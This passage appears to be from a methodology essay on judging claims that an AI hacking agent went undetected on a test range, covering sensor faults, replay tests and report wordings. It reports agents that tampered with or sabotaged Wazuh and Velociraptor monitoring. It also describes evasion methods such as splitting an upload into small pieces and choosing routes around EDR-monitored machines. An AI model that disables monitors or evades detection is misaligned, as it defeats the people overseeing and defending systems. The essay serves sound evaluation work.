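For the four telemetry-only actions, the evaluator searches the logs for the records. If all four records are there, the sensors recorded the agent's actions, but no rule on the range would have raised an alert for them, whoever performed them. An analyst who searched the logs could have found the agent. A missing record of the SSH login needs the same investigation as a missing alert.

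The map shows only that nobody has tested whether the sensors report the last three actions. These include the theft itself, so the map has no test results to support the headline "agent steals backup undetected."

### How unlikely the silence was

A short calculation shows how surprising the silence on the five alerting actions is. Let d_i be the chance that action i raises an alert when someone performs it as in the test and the sensors are working. Let c be the chance that one shared fault, such as a stopped connection to the SIEM, silenced everything. If the agent acted just as the tests did, then:

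chance of silence = c + (1 − c) × (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) × … × (1 − d_n)

The first term covers runs with a shared fault, which guarantees that no action is detected, and the second covers runs without one, in which each action has to go undetected separately.

Suppose each of the five tests raised an alert in all ten of its repeats. By the 95% standard used for the map, the true alert rate for each could still be as low as 0.74, so a cautious evaluator uses that figure. With c = 0.05:

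0.05 + 0.95 × 0.26⁵ = 0.05 + 0.0011 ≈ 0.051

Nearly all of the result, about 98%, comes from the shared fault. Even perfect rules would leave it at 0.05.

The 0.051 figure is the chance of silence if the agent acted like the tests, not the chance that the agent wasn't stealthy. The chance that it evaded the rules also depends on how likely evasion was before the silence was observed. If the evaluator initially gave the agent a 10% chance of performing all five actions in ways that the rules miss, the silence raises that to about 65%, and a shared fault accounts for 34%. If the evaluator began at 1%, evasion rises to only 16%, and a fault accounts for 82%.

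The formula also assumes that, when there is no shared fault, failures to alert on different actions are independent. Real products can violate this assumption. In the tests by Prinos and Brush, Defender's automated response depended on which account was used, so an agent using a different account could have escaped that response at every step. A rule exclusion that covers several actions has a similar effect.

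If either all five actions in the example trigger alerts or none do, they provide only one chance of an alert. The probability of silence then rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.26, or about 0.30, so silence would be unremarkable. Counting each sensor once is a reasonable middle course. The five alerts come from three sensors, so the probability of silence would be 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.26³, or about 0.067. The evaluator should publish the range of results rather than only the lowest.

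### Why to test again after the run

More testing before the run would barely lower the chance of getting no alerts. Raising the lower bound on each alert rate from 0.74 to 0.90 would take 19 more repeats of each test, 95 in all, and every repeat would have to raise an alert. The chance of getting no alerts would then fall from 0.051 to 0.050. The extra tests can't reduce c, because a sensor can fail after the last of them.

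A control after the run can reduce c, the chance of a shared fault. If five of 100 such runs have a shared fault, and four of those faults last long enough for the controls to expose them, 96 runs pass and only one of those had a fault. That lowers c from 0.05 to about 0.01 and the chance of silence to about 0.012. When the control passes, the evaluator who began with a 10% chance of evasion ends at 90% instead of 65%, and the one who began at 1% ends at 46% instead of 16%.

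The controls have to cover every sensor that should have raised an alert. In the example, these are the network monitor, the workstation's EDR and the server logs. An alert on the scan wouldn't show that the file server was still forwarding its logs.

The value of c is usually a judgement. Supporting c = 5% by the same 95% standard would take 59 batches in a row without a shared fault, and few teams have run that many. It is more honest to state the assumed value and repeat the calculation with a higher one. At c = 0.20, the chance of silence before any later control is about 0.20.

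The agent may also cause the fault. Balassone and colleagues list sabotage of both Wazuh and Velociraptor among the techniques they observed in one of the two undetected Lazarus imitations. In another run, the agent imitating APT41 tampered with Wazuh's configuration file. A control after either attack would have shown whether Wazuh still raised alerts. If it didn't, the right claim would be that the agent had disabled the monitoring, which ATT&CK now lists separately from stealth.

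### Replaying the agent's commands

The team can test the three untested actions by restoring a clean copy of the range, running the agent's own commands there and checking what the sensors report. The precautions for atomic tests, such as using a realistic account, also apply.

If a replay of the agent's version of an action raises no alert, the range may be unable to detect that action at all. To show evasion, the tester therefore also runs an ordinary version, such as a published atomic test, and compares the two.

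| Ordinary version on the copy | Agent's version on the copy | Most likely explanation of the original silence |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | No alert | The agent's version avoids the rule |
| Alert | Alert | A sensor failed, or the agent interfered with it |
| No alert | No alert | The range doesn't detect this action |
| No alert | Alert | A sensor failed, and the agent's version is the easier one to detect |

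In the example, suppose the agent uploaded the backup in hundreds of small pieces. On the copy, one large upload raises an alert and the small pieces don't, so the agent's method avoids the rule. The two actions in the backup program don't raise an alert in either version, so those are gaps in the range. The evaluator can now describe all 12 actions, and only the upload gives some support to a claim of stealth.

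An evaluator who wants an impressive result could pick an unusually noisy version as the ordinary one. It would be better if someone who hasn't seen the replay results chose the ordinary version, or if the team used the most common method in ATT&CK's examples.

Replay has several limits:

- **Commands depend on the original run.** They may contain passwords, session tokens or process numbers that don't exist on the copy. The tester has to replace them, and a replacement could affect whether a rule matches.
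- **Timing changes the evidence.** An AI agent may spend a minute choosing its next command, while a script can send 20 in that time. A rule that counts failed logins per minute might fire on the script but not on the agent. The replay should keep the original intervals.
- **Products change.** Prinos and Brush turned off the automatic submission of file samples to Microsoft. On a range that leaves submission on, the vendor could receive the agent's homemade tool during the run and detect it by the time of the replay.
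- **A replay can't adapt.** If a product blocks the fourth command, the script can't show what the agent would have tried instead. Running the agent again would produce a new attack rather than a replay.

A replay also can't show that the sensors were working during the original run, so the team still needs the controls afterwards. The map should mark replayed entries as added after the run.

### What reporting guidance asks for

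General guidance on AI evaluations supports careful claims of this kind. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to define precisely what they are measuring, because the definition limits what they can claim. It also advises them to measure distinct components separately. For an undetected run, the components are the agent's behaviour and the sensors' coverage. However, the document does not cover interpreting results or testing agents.

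It also notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result is internally valid if its cause is the one the evaluator gives. Crediting an agent with stealth when it went undetected because a log was disconnected would clearly violate that requirement.

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests under which evaluators state what results would show that a conclusion is false, and whether they registered those conditions in advance. They expect the standard to be relatively straightforward to extend to cybersecurity. For a stealth claim, evaluators could register that the claim fails if any control after the run raises no alert.

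*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft guide to automated tests of language models that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2026. One of the guide's practices is to report qualified claims. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports that practice and adds that evaluators should not present a single run as proof of a reliable capability. In their own study of 14 models, the Princeton researchers ran each task five times and found that an agent often gets different results under identical conditions.

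In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry department (ISED) likewise asks evaluators to explain where their results may not generalise and to disclose their relationship with the developer. Evaluators on a range should also disclose their relationship with the sensor's vendor.

### Wordings for an undetected run

The following wordings are proposals based on the reasoning above, not part of that guidance. They run from weakest to strongest.

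| Evidence | Wording |
|---|---|
| No sensor tests | "The run produced no alerts. Nobody tested whether the sensors would have reported the agent's actions." |
| Tests before the run, but no action matches an alerting entry | "The run produced no alerts. None of the agent's actions matched a test that raises an alert on this range." |
| Five actions match alerting entries, with no controls after the run | "Five actions raised no alert, although tested versions of them did before the run. A sensor failure during the run could explain this." |
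| The same, with successful controls before and after | "Five actions raised no alert, although the sensors passed controls before and after the run. The agent may have avoided the rules. A temporary fault remains possible." |
| The same, with a comparison by replay | "The agent performed five actions in ways that avoid this range's rules. In ten replays, its versions raised no alert, while ordinary versions did." |
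| The same result in several runs | "The agent avoided these alerts in nine of ten runs." |

Each wording should include the number of actions that were untested or telemetry-only. For the invented run, before any replay, the full statement might read: "The agent completed 12 actions without an alert. Tested versions of five of them raise alerts on this range. The sensors recorded another four, but this range has no working alert for them. Nobody had tested the last three, including the theft of the backup."

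Even the last wording in the table applies only to specific actions, rules and dates. It does not support the broader claim that "the agent can evade EDR", because another EDR product may monitor different signs of the same action.

### Matching limits on a claim of detection

A claim that an agent was detected needs similar care. At its weakest, the claim means only that an alert appeared during the run. Ordinary activity, a leftover from an earlier exercise or the team's own control could have caused that alert.

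A stronger claim is that an alert identified the agent's process, account or connection. Even then, the alert may have been triggered by the software that connects the model to the machine, and the same model with different software might not trigger it. If the rule also did not fire during the negative control, the evaluator can add that the rule distinguished the action from ordinary activity on the range.

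The claim that a defender detected the attack is true only if a person or an AI defender recognised it. This is easier on a quiet range than on an operational network. Prinos and Brush cite a four-year study of network alerts in which analysts received 24,000 to 134,000 a day, with only 0.01% associated with true attacks, or roughly 2 to 13 a day. An alert that is the only one on a range could easily go unread among that many.

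A claim that an agent was detected should also include which action triggered the alert and when, because defenders have a chance to stop the theft only if the alert comes before the upload, such as on the first scan.

An agent that raises one alert may still have been stealthy. Suppose exactly one of the five alerting actions in the invented run had raised an alert. The chance of this would be 0.95 × 5 × 0.74 × 0.26⁴, or about 0.016, if the agent had acted like the tests, compared with 0.051 for complete silence. A run with one alert can be better evidence of partial evasion than a run with none, because the alert rules out a fault that silenced everything from the start. The evidence is strongest if the alert comes late in the run and from the same sensor that covers the silent actions. An early alert from the network monitor wouldn't show that the server logs were still arriving an hour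 later.

### New methods and disputed labels

One objection is that the most capable agents will invent methods for which no test exists. The map would then have the fewest test results where stealth matters most, so the stealthiest agents would get the least credit for going undetected.

A new script is often not a new implementation, since Feffer doesn't count a change of tool alone as one. If an agent writes its own program to create a scheduled task, and the program makes the same system calls as PowerShell's task commands, the PowerShell test represents that program reasonably well for sensors that record the resulting task. But it represents the program poorly for a rule that reads PowerShell's script text, so the evaluator still has to check what data the rule uses.

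If the method is new, the action stays untested until someone replays it. The replay may show that the sensors can't report the action at all, which defenders would urgently want to know whether or not the agent counts as stealthy. But without an ordinary version of the action to compare, the evaluator can't say that the agent avoided an alert an ordinary attacker would have raised.

The matching also involves judgement, and two analysts may give the same command different ATT&CK labels. The evaluator can avoid most of this problem by using the labels only to find candidate matches, then comparing the commands and the records they should produce. Two people can do the matching separately, before they see which alerts appeared. If they disagree about an action, the evaluator can repeat the calculation without it.

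In the invented run, assuming independence, dropping one of the five alerting actions raises the chance of no alert only from 0.051 to 0.054. If the analysts agree on only one match, that chance rises to 0.30, and the run supports very little.

### Real networks have blind spots too

A more serious objection is that real companies also have unmonitored servers and broken rules. Stealing a backup through a blind spot does the same harm whether or not the attacker was skilful. On this view, discounting a lack of alerts in a blind spot makes the agent look less dangerous than it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that cyber evaluations can understate real-world risk, for example by failing to draw out a model's full abilities.

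A report can validly state that the agent stole the backup and no alert appeared, even if the map shows a gap in sensor coverage there. But that result applies only to networks with similar gaps. A claim that the agent is stealthy should also hold on a network where the sensors work, and the lack of alerts in a blind spot is not evidence that it does.

The distinction also matters for company thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum reports that several thresholds refer to well-defended targets, with little agreement on what counts as best practice. Meta's example of a network protected by best practice is "Fully patched, MFA-protected" (MFA is multi-factor authentication). Patching and MFA help prevent break-ins but don't detect them. An agent could defeat such a network while every sensor was off. That result would be relevant to Meta's threshold, but very weak evidence for the "hard-to-detect"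 part of Anthropic's.

Finding a blind spot can itself be a skill, since an agent might check which machines run an EDR program and choose a route around them. To test for this, a team could build two equivalent routes to the goal and toss a coin before each run to decide which one has working sensors. The routes should otherwise look alike, so that the agent has no other clue to follow. An agent that ignored the sensors would have only about a 1% chance of taking the unmonitored route in at least nine of ten runs. That result would be good evidence that the agent was responding to the sensors or to something that changed with them.

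### The cost of testing

Prinos and Brush estimate that an experiment takes 10 to 20 hours if it reaches their limit of ten rounds. Their setup also needs a commercial attacker, cloud machines and Microsoft's E5 licence. Most research groups could not repeat this full testing for every technique in ATT&CK.

A claim about one run needs much less testing. In the example, the evaluator needs ten repeats of five short tests and a few controls after the run. At five minutes each, the 50 repeats take about four hours. If the EDR product reports a process only once an hour, the team has to spread the repeats over most of a day, but it can run the five tests in parallel and do other work in between.

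The first few repeats are worth the effort. With only three successful repeats of each test, the alert rates could be as low as 0.37, and the cautious estimate for the chance of silence is 0.14 instead of 0.051. After about ten repeats, extra time is better spent on controls after the run. Replays can wait until a silent action matters to the conclusion, as the upload does here. A team that can do none of this can still use the first wording in the table.
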